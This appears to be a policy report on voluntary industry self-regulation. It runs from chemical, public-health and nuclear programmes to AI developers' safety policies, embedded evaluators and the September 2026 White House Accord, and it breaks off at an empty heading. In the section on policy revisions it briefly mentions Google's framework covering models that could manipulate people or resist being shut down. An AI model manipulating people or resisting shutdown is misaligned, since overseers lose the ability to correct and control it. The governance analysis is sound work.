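The chemical industry still reports its progress without comparing members to non-members. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) says that nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether Responsible Care caused any of the reduction.

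### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000 to encourage companies to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. A company joins by having its chief executive write a letter of support. It then reports on its own progress every year, and nobody verifies the reports. During the 2000s, a company could go several years without reporting before the Compact removed it.

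Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, compared members of the UN Global Compact with non-members among 2,950 large US companies from 2000 to 2010. Analysts had rated each company's "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, separately from its "concerns", such as hazardous waste or a labour scandal. After joining, members gained more strengths than other companies, but also more concerns. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members took cheap steps that looked good and avoided the expensive ones.

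Only 42 of the companies were members, which is the study's biggest weakness. Analysts may also look harder for scandals at a company that has publicly promised to behave well. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and still found more concerns among members. The increase shrank but didn't disappear when they compared members only with companies of similar size and profits. The result applies to big American companies and may not hold for a small manufacturer elsewhere, which might have more to learn from the other members.

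### How many pledges would have happened anyway

England's Department of Health launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in March 2011. Companies and other organisations chose from a list of pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work, published a plan, and reported on it each year. More than 750 had joined by January 2015.

Every part of the country was eligible, so there was no obvious comparison group. In *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (2015), Knai, Petticrew and colleagues looked instead for additionality in the plans, meaning actions that the deal could have prompted. Researchers read the plans for four of the eight alcohol pledges, first independently and then in pairs, and judged each action. For example, a brewer that wrote "we have done this since 2007" scored no additionality, while a promise to develop a new low-alcohol beer by a certain date could score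 highly.

An evaluation of 432 actions concluded that the deal had probably brought about 11% of them and possibly another 24%. The remaining 65% had already happened or were already under way. For example, many companies promised to put health information on their labels, which the industry had already agreed to do in 2007.

These are judgements about documents the companies wrote, and other readers might have classified the actions differently. But the researchers accepted every plan as written, and companies have little reason to understate their contributions, so the true share of new actions may well be lower.

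Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, judged that 37% of the actions under six food pledges were clearly under way already and another 37% possibly were. The pledges also left out the measures with the best evidence, including higher prices for unhealthy food, limits on marketing and cuts in sugar, so a company could have kept all its promises without doing what was most likely to improve people's diets.

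Reporting got worse over time. Of the alcohol plans that seemed to promise something new, 92% had a progress report in 2013 and 75% had one in 2014, and 14% of the 2014 reports repeated the previous year's text. The department asked companies eight numerical questions about their labels in 2012, but a year later it asked them only to describe their progress.

The pledge to reduce the amount of alcohol sold did much better than the other alcohol pledges. Companies that signed it were the most likely to do something new, and most reported figures. However, they mostly launched and promoted weaker drinks, and few removed alcohol from existing ones. If customers drank the new products in addition to the old ones, total alcohol consumption could have gone up.

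### A voluntary programme that reduced salt

The best British case for voluntary action is an earlier programme on salt. From the early 2000s, the Food Standards Agency combined public campaigns with agreements under which manufacturers changed their recipes. Knai and colleagues cite a 16% fall in average salt intake. Because the campaigns ran alongside the agreements, it is hard to say how much of the fall the agreements caused, but recipe changes also affect shoppers who never see the campaigns.

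The Responsibility Deal then gave companies more freedom to set and monitor their own salt targets. *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake* (Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues, 2019) uses urine samples to compare the trend in salt intake before and after this change. It projects that continuing the deal from 2019 to 2025 could lead to about 26,000 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 3,800 of stomach cancer.

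The projection assumes that the earlier trend could have continued. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought progress had slowed partly because many people dislike unsalted food, and also doubted the link with stomach cancer. Manufacturers may have made the easy cuts first. The comparison is still useful because it involves the same industry and ingredient, and one of the main changes was in who controlled the targets.

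### Why pledges fail and what helps

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems that economists expect with self-regulation. Poor performers join because membership makes them look like everyone else. They can then skip the work if nobody can see whether they do it. Even a well-meaning company may leave the expense to others, since the whole industry shares the benefit of a better reputation.

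A less obvious problem is that the chemical companies were protecting their reputation, which King and Lenox note a trade association can improve without reducing any pollution. Fishermen don't have this problem, because agreeing to catch fewer fish directly protects the fish they live on.

Sociologists have reasons to be more hopeful, since members can shame one another, adopt new values or learn better methods without a formal penalty. A pledge may also prepare companies for a law. Much of the Responsible Care program later became compulsory, and its members had presumably had some practice by then. But a pledge can also delay a law if legislators think it has solved the problem, and none of these studies measured which effect was larger.

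Nuclear power is the easiest example for supporters of self-regulation to defend. American operators run a joint safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied the institute and considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute was backed by a government regulator. Twice it gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few operators, and they hardly competed with one another.

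Andrew King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes face pressure from government or campaign groups, and have impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. Later evidence on certification suggests the checks need to cover results as well as procedures. Knai and colleagues would add promises that go beyond what companies already do, and clear penalties for failing to show progress.

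Nobody has tested these features one at a time. The nuclear programme had several of them together, so it can't show which mattered most. The accident results show that a programme can work without most of them if companies benefit from keeping the promise.

### A starting expectation

Suppose a company announces ten measures under a pledge with no outside check and no penalty. If the alcohol figures are a guide, one would be clearly new and two or three more might be. If the food figures are, two or three would be new and the total could be as high as six. A reasonable first guess is that about a quarter of the measures are new. The effect on the underlying problem is likely to be small, because new measures are often the cheap ones.

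An assessor should raise this estimate if an outside body sets a numerical target and measures the result, if a regulator can step in when the company fails to keep its promise, or if breaking the promise would lose the company money. The assessor should lower it if the company joined in the middle of a scandal or if its plan describes things it had already done. The size of each adjustment is a matter of judgement because the studies are too few and too different to supply a formula.

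### How far this applies to AI

The small number of leading AI developers should make cooperation easier, since each has a large stake in the industry's reputation and can watch the others closely. But an AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas nuclear operators had little reason to fear that a rival would overtake them while they fixed a fault. Competition law may also stop developers from punishing one another, as King and Lenox say it often does when an industry tries to enforce its own agreements.

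Pledges are also harder to evaluate in industries with few companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their draft that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join at the same time, which leaves no outsiders to compare them with. Serious accidents are also rare. The chemical study had 304 in almost 24,000 plant-years of data. At the same rate, six developers would together average less than one accident in ten years, far too few to show whether a pledge had made any difference. If a single accident could be catastrophic, waiting for more data would also be dangerous.

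Pollution researchers could agree to count toxic emissions, which plants had to report by law. AI has no agreed measure of harm. An evaluator can count the tests a developer ran, but this is closer to checking a management system than to measuring emissions. AI also changes much faster than chemical plants do, so a promise to run a particular test may be out of date before the first annual report.

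The difference between accidents and pollution probably applies to AI better than any of the percentages. Developers have their own reasons to prevent theft of their models and failures that would embarrass them in front of customers, so pledges on these subjects have a good chance of changing what they do. Promises to delay a profitable model, or to pay for protecting people who aren't customers, are more like promises to cut unregulated pollution. An assessor should start with low expectations for those promises and ask who outside the company can check the result and act on it.

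## Testing whether AI safety commitments bind or advertise

The record in other industries justifies low expectations for any AI safety promise that nobody outside the company can check. An assessor still has to work out whether each promise limits what the company does or mainly improves its image. Some promises do both, and a company can sincerely make a promise that doesn't limit it at all.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

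Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. A cyclist who signals a left turn, for example, has no reason to mislead the driver behind. But a developer that wants a government contract gains from looking careful whether or not it is, so the government can learn very little from the developer's word alone.

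In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how job applicants can show ability that an employer can't observe. A degree can be evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find it much harder to get one. A safety promise can likewise be a costly signal if a company without good intentions would find it too expensive to imitate.

Suppose a developer promises to hold back any model that fails an outside safety test. If customers believe the promise, they give the developer contracts worth $200 million (all figures here are invented). A careful developer rarely fails the test, so keeping the promise costs it $50 million in delays. A careless developer fails often, so keeping the promise would cost it $300 million.

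| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Promises and keeps its word | +$150 million | −$100 million |
| Promises, breaks its word and gets away with it | +$200 million | +$200 million |
| Promises nothing | 0 | 0 |

Customers can use a safety promise to tell careful developers from careless ones only if companies have to keep it, because then only the careful ones would make it. If nobody can check, careless developers make the same promise and customers learn nothing from it.

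The checks don't have to be perfect, but they need to be more reliable when penalties are weaker. If getting caught costs the careless developer $500 million in fines and lost business, copying the promise is profitable only while the chance of getting caught is below 40%. If getting caught costs $250 million, copying is profitable until the chance reaches 80%.

Spending a lot on a safety message doesn't by itself show that a developer cares about safety. A $50 million advertising campaign costs a careless developer the same as one that cares, so it can't distinguish them. Good intentions also matter less than people tend to think. If the contracts were worth $350 million and the careless developer would probably get caught breaking its promise, keeping the promise would be its most profitable choice, and the public would be as safe as if it cared.

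### From ethics washing to safetywashing

The term "ethics washing" became common around 2018 and 2019, when technology companies responded to scandals by publishing ethical principles. It adapts "greenwashing", the older word for exaggerated environmental claims. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) cites Rodrigo Ochigame's 2019 argument that companies promoted the new field of "ethical AI" to steer regulators away from strict rules and towards self-governance. More specific terms followed, such as "fairwashing" for false claims that a model is fair.

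The term "safetywashing" spread from 2022 among people who worry about AI catastrophes. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues used it as the title of a paper on safety benchmarks, the standard tests that developers cite as evidence of progress. They found that scores on many of these benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a company could build a more powerful model and truthfully announce a better "safety" score.

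Yew and Judge define washing as promoting a good value as the defining quality of a practice that has bad effects. Washing is hard to prove because the accuser has to show the bad effects, and an accuser who alleges a pretext also has to show the motive. Yew and Judge mostly avoid alleging either one and ask how a safety measure affects the law.

### Safety as an argument against rules

Yew and Judge build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described in 2003 how the designers of file-sharing networks used code to reduce the burden of copyright law. They distinguish technology that puts an activity beyond the reach of existing law from technology that influences future law.

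Their examples of the first include a 2018 deal between Google and Mastercard. The companies combined encrypted records to find out whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. Encryption hid shoppers' details, but it also supported an argument that the records were no longer personal data and that privacy law therefore didn't apply.

Safety tests are Yew and Judge's main example of the second. Leading developers have published if-then commitments, which promise certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. They describe the tests behind these commitments as scientific and rigorous, but they have also told governments that the science of testing is too young for detailed laws. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote about SB 1047, a Californian bill, that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively,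 too early". Yew and Judge compare the strategy to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land to deprive a larger fire of fuel.

The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. A test can be good enough to guide a company that may revise its policy next month, yet too unreliable to write into a statute. Yew and Judge also don't claim that the safety measures are ineffective. Under the three-part test for capture, Yew and Judge provide good evidence of what companies asked for but much less evidence that these requests changed the rules. Their strongest case is the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source systems. Google had requested this exemption in 2021, but open-source groups wanted it too.

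Their paper is still a useful warning for officials, because even a promise a company keeps can persuade legislators not to pass a law.

### Five tests

An assessor can put the same questions to any safety promise:

1. Is it specific? A critic should be able to describe an act that would break it. "We take security seriously" fails, and "we will publish test results before each release" passes.
2. Can outsiders verify it? The best evidence comes from people whom the company can't dismiss or silence, and the worst is the company's own summary.
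3. Does keeping it cost something? The cost should be higher for a careless company than for a careful one.
4. Who can enforce it? This could be a court, a regulator, a customer with a termination clause, or nobody.
5. Has it survived commercial pressure? The company should have kept it at least once when breaking it would have been profitable.

The second and fourth tests deserve the most weight when a promise is new, because they show whether a careless company can copy it. The fifth test is the most convincing but takes time, and a company that has never faced a hard choice has neither passed nor failed it.

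### What happened to the White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether there is public evidence that the 16 companies kept these commitments.

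The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each based on the original wording, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two people independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

Companies scored about 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

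| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run it. The study reports two averages for weight security, one with Palantir, a data analysis company, scored at zero and one with it scored at full marks. Weight security has the lowest average of the eight in both cases.

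A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that a company had kept its promise, so a low score doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a developer has good reason not to describe its defences against thieves in detail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company met each of the security indicators, so some disclosure is possible.

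Some scores are probably too high. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated content, many of them because they made no audio or images to mark. The eight companies that did make audio or images averaged 84%. The wording was also so vague that a company could earn a point for one helpful step. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

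In their public reporting, all 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Describing capabilities helps to sell a model, so companies would have done it without the commitments. This is the additionality problem again, and the study can't resolve it without a comparison group. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, but the members are also the largest developers and may have been doing this work before they signed.

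A pledge on elections had similar weaknesses. In February 2024, 20 technology companies promised at the Munich Security Conference to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, reviewed the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) and criticised the pledge's lack of reporting requirements and independent checks, which left the public relying largely on the companies' own accounts.

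Independent ratings cover more than a single pledge. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of experts graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, got a D or lower. None got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The institute campaigns for much slower AI development, and a different panel might grade less harshly. But the order of the top three closely matches the study of the White House commitments. Both rely heavily on what companies disclose, however, so they could share a bias.

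### How three developers rewrote their safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their main safety policies since early 2025, and each policy now makes some allowance for what competitors do.

Anthropic's change was the biggest. PC Gamer quotes the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, whose system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fall behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Instead, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with a section headed "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety" and includes an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

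Anthropic blamed the change on "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Holden Karnofsky, who had written about if-then commitments in 2024, argued for the change from inside the company. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky thinks such specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops while others continue may leave the world no safer.

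That argument may be right, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023. If the company had meant the pause to depend on its rivals, it could have written that down. Instead, officials and employees read a promise without that condition, and Anthropic removed the promise when keeping it looked likely to hurt its business. It did so openly, which is much better than a secret breach. But a promise that a company can cancel when keeping it would hurt the business does not protect people when they need it.

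The new version has some advantages over the old one. Anthropic (2026) says it wanted more transparency and accountability, and the policy now provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external reviewers. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update so far. On the five tests, Anthropic replaced a demanding promise that outsiders could barely check with less demanding ones that they can check more easily. The policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, so anyone who wants to hold the company to its words should save a dated copy.

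OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models by how dangerous they were, and only those that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place could go on sale. The April 2025 revision added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI reasoned that such a release could change the overall risk, but promised to confirm that it had, announce any adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

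In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development" or add further precautions. The February 2025 version presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and Google's adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google reasoned that one company's safeguards do little for society if others have none. Not every revision weakened the framework. In September 2025 Google extended it to models that could manipulate people or resist being shut down.

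OpenAI's exception is the easiest of the three to monitor, because it names the event that triggers it and requires an announcement. Google's is much looser, since almost any difference between companies could justify using it. No outside body can enforce any of the three voluntary policies as such. An assessor who finds one of these policies cited in an alliance agreement should check whether the agreement fixes a particular version or lets the company change its obligations by revising the policy.

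### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced an action Anthropic had already taken, rather than a promise. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

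The delay looks like a significant sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

However, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its share price had recently dipped below its $83 offering price. A morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else in the announcement. But if a delay raises a company's value, a rival that is careless about safety could afford to delay too.

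What Anthropic would have done otherwise is also hard to know. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake after such a public statement. That is plausible, and the reassignment of staff suggests a real change of plan. Internal schedules from before the decision would settle the question.

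The benefit to the public is separate from the cost to Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long the waiting would delay dangerous capabilities and got a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. That estimate means each day of waiting delays dangerous capabilities by between one and two hours. The delay is so short probably mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

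As an experiment, Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long such a wait would delay superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

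| Measure | What it postpones | Median estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
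| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The two sets of estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so an error in it would affect every row. The estimates for the 14-day wait also assume that Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research, but the wait is an experiment, which doesn't commit Anthropic to continuing it. Lifland describes wide uncertainty around the results for the longer wait.

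The estimates still suggest that the two-week wait, though less dramatic, could matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model and slows the process by which each model helps build the next. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon. Anyone who thinks the danger is close and severe will probably agree. A reasonable explanation for the gap between 14 days and 60 is that a company loses less by waiting when its competitors have to wait too. However, Anthropic decides which models "advance the frontier", which leaves it some room to avoid the wait.

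Anthropic said it delayed pretraining to improve security and alignment, so it would be unfair to judge the delay only by how many days it postponed danger. The company should be able to show what improved. For example, it could publish the standard the new model had to meet, whether the company met it by January, and who checked. If pretraining starts on schedule and Anthropic has published none of this, the delay will look more like advertising.

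### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't see training schedules, so the value of these measures depends on having someone inside who can. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei describes this as the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and cites the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic gave details in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI described its own arrangement a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

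| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | The evaluators publish independently |
| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also request delays |

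Anthropic gives METR broader access than it gives its other evaluators. OpenAI gives access to more organisations, which makes it harder for one friendly evaluator to shape the overall assessment, but an agreed scope can exclude topics the company would rather not discuss. An assessor should ask to see the scope and ask whether evaluators may report requests that the company did not meet.

Both arrangements do much better on verification than anything in the 2023 commitments. They do less well on enforcement. A bank supervisor can legally order a bank to act. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't stop a training run, and the public evidence doesn't show that it could stop either company from ending the arrangement. Ending it would bring the company bad headlines, and perhaps lose it contracts if customers had come to rely on the reports.

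Evaluators who work alongside a company's engineers for two years may also adopt their view of what counts as an acceptable risk, a problem bank regulators know well as cultural capture. Rotating evaluators and paying them from a source the company doesn't control would help. An early sign of independence would be a report that embarrasses the company and leads to a change.

### Do voluntary policies lead to law?

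The best defence of voluntary policies is that they let companies try out safeguards before legislators make them compulsory. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is good evidence for this. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. Companies had invented such frameworks two years earlier, and legislators could see that they were workable.

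The EU's code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to write a safety framework with defined levels of risk. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Fines for breaching the Act's duties on these models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion.

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a careless developer that faced only this fine would still copy a promise worth $200 million, even if it were certain to get caught. The law therefore works mainly through publicity, including its protection for whistleblowers, while the European fine could deter such a developer by itself.

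SB 53 also leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer. A company must keep the promises in its current framework, but it can weaken them if it publishes the new version and explains why. It can also put its most ambitious promises outside the framework. Anthropic published a separate document to comply with SB 53, and still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework". Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after the law took effect.

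So voluntary policies influenced the law in ways that support both sides of the argument. Legislators got a workable model sooner than they would have by starting from nothing. But they also adopted a form of regulation in which each company writes its own rules, which is close to what Yew and Judge feared. It is unknown how much stricter the laws would have been without the companies' policies. A stricter law was far from certain, since California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, the tougher bill from 2024.

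Whether a company supports laws that would make its promises compulsory is more informative than the promises themselves. Anthropic objected to detailed legislation in 2024 but supported SB 53 in 2025. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) argues that safety advocates were right to start with transparency laws but that these are no longer enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, along with limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

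Some details of Amodei's position are hard to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei also says that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. A developer that mainly wanted safety laws to protect itself would ask for the opposite. OpenAI moved some way in that direction in August 2025, when it asked California to treat companies that had signed the EU code as complying with the state's own requirements. This would have let a voluntary code replace a state law, though it may have been a sensible way to avoid duplicate paperwork.

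Until there is a bill, a company risks little by stating principles in an essay. Once Congress starts drafting legislation, an assessor should compare the five principles with the amendments that Anthropic's lobbyists request. The company's support for compulsory embedded evaluators is weak evidence of commitment, because it already has them and the law would mostly burden others.

A badly designed law can also make things worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which one company builds a general AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. Weak safety standards that apply only to the second company can backfire, perhaps because the first company leaves the safety work to the second. Stronger standards for both companies can leave them both better off than no regulation, because each can count on the other to do its part.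 The model is a simplification, and nobody has tested it on a real law. But it supports the idea that companies may want a rule to bind them when their own promises can't.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers often say they can't keep an expensive promise alone. The reasoning is the same as in an arms race. If two developers both slow down, both are safer. But each does best commercially if it continues while the other waits, so neither trusts the other to stop.

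Anthropic's own conduct in 2026 shows that this is partly true. In February, competition led it to give up its promise to pause, but in November it delayed a training run without waiting for anyone else. The two decisions are compatible, because a six-week delay sacrifices much less than a pause with no fixed end. They suggest that competition limits what a company can do alone but still leaves it some room to act. When a company says that its rivals leave it no choice, an assessor should ask how long it could wait without losing customers, and whether it has ever tried waiting.

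Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice, he says. Mowshowitz likes the idea but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they expect it to value. OpenAI's embedded evaluators may be an example of this race, since they arrived two months after Anthropic's commitment. But the White House Accord of September 2026 encouraged similar steps between the two, so it is hard to say whether the accord or Anthropic's commitment had more influence.

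The obvious solution is for the companies to commit jointly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a suggestion by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers commit to common limits they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI better. One limit would use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. More capable models usually score lower.

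A shared numerical limit would be specific, but companies could get around it. Larsen and colleagues point out that someone could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text poorly and so stay within the limit. Pachocki himself lists other problems, including that scores are hard to compare between companies and that a model can improve a lot after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think the limit would help but prefer other ways of slowing down.

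A joint promise may also break competition law, which generally lets a company decide alone to produce less but treats an agreement between competitors to do so as a possible cartel. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

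A lawsuit is only an allegation, and several executives can reach the same opinion without agreeing to act on it. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even useful conversations. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, and he wrote in September that some kinds of coordination would need government support. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for an exemption.

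Altman is right about most of the promises that matter to an assessor. Each company can publish test results, admit evaluators, protect its weights and delay its own models without consulting anyone. Antitrust law is a reasonable excuse only for failing to agree on a common pace. An exemption would also carry risks, because companies allowed to discuss safety could also discuss prices. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

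A law that sets the same limit for everyone avoids most of this difficulty, because the companies don't have to agree on anything. Until such a law exists, a public partner can ask a developer to state in advance exactly which actions by which rivals would release it from its promise, and who would decide whether those actions had occurred. A developer that refuses to answer remains free to drop its promise whenever it likes.

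## A worked assessment of the White House Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest the leading American developers have come to a joint safety promise. Six executives signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Despite its name, the accord is not limited to AI far more capable than people. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced an order, signed the same day, that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use.

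### What the companies promised

Trump posted the Accord on his social media platform. It runs to two pages, one of them for signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which sets out four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most advanced ones:

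1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and after release. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
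4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

This arrangement resembles the way a large American company oversees its accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. But the outside auditor of a company's accounts checks them against standards that the company didn't write, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a company that sets modest goals for its controls could pass easily.

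The text leaves several other things open:

- It doesn't define a frontier model, so it is unclear how much applies to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips.
- It doesn't explain what makes an auditor independent. The company could pay the auditor, buy other services from the same firm and dismiss it after a bad report.
- It promises the public "confidence" but doesn't require anyone to publish the findings.
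- It requires companies to fix problems but not to delay or withdraw a model while they do so.

The board committee's independence is also a stronger safeguard at some companies than at others. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so directors who defied him could lose their seats.

The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, and that they would take the steps whether or not a law required them. Because they wrote "may", they are not committed to supporting such a law, but a legislator could still quote the sentence to any signatory whose lobbyists later opposed a bill containing the same four layers.

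### Who gave what

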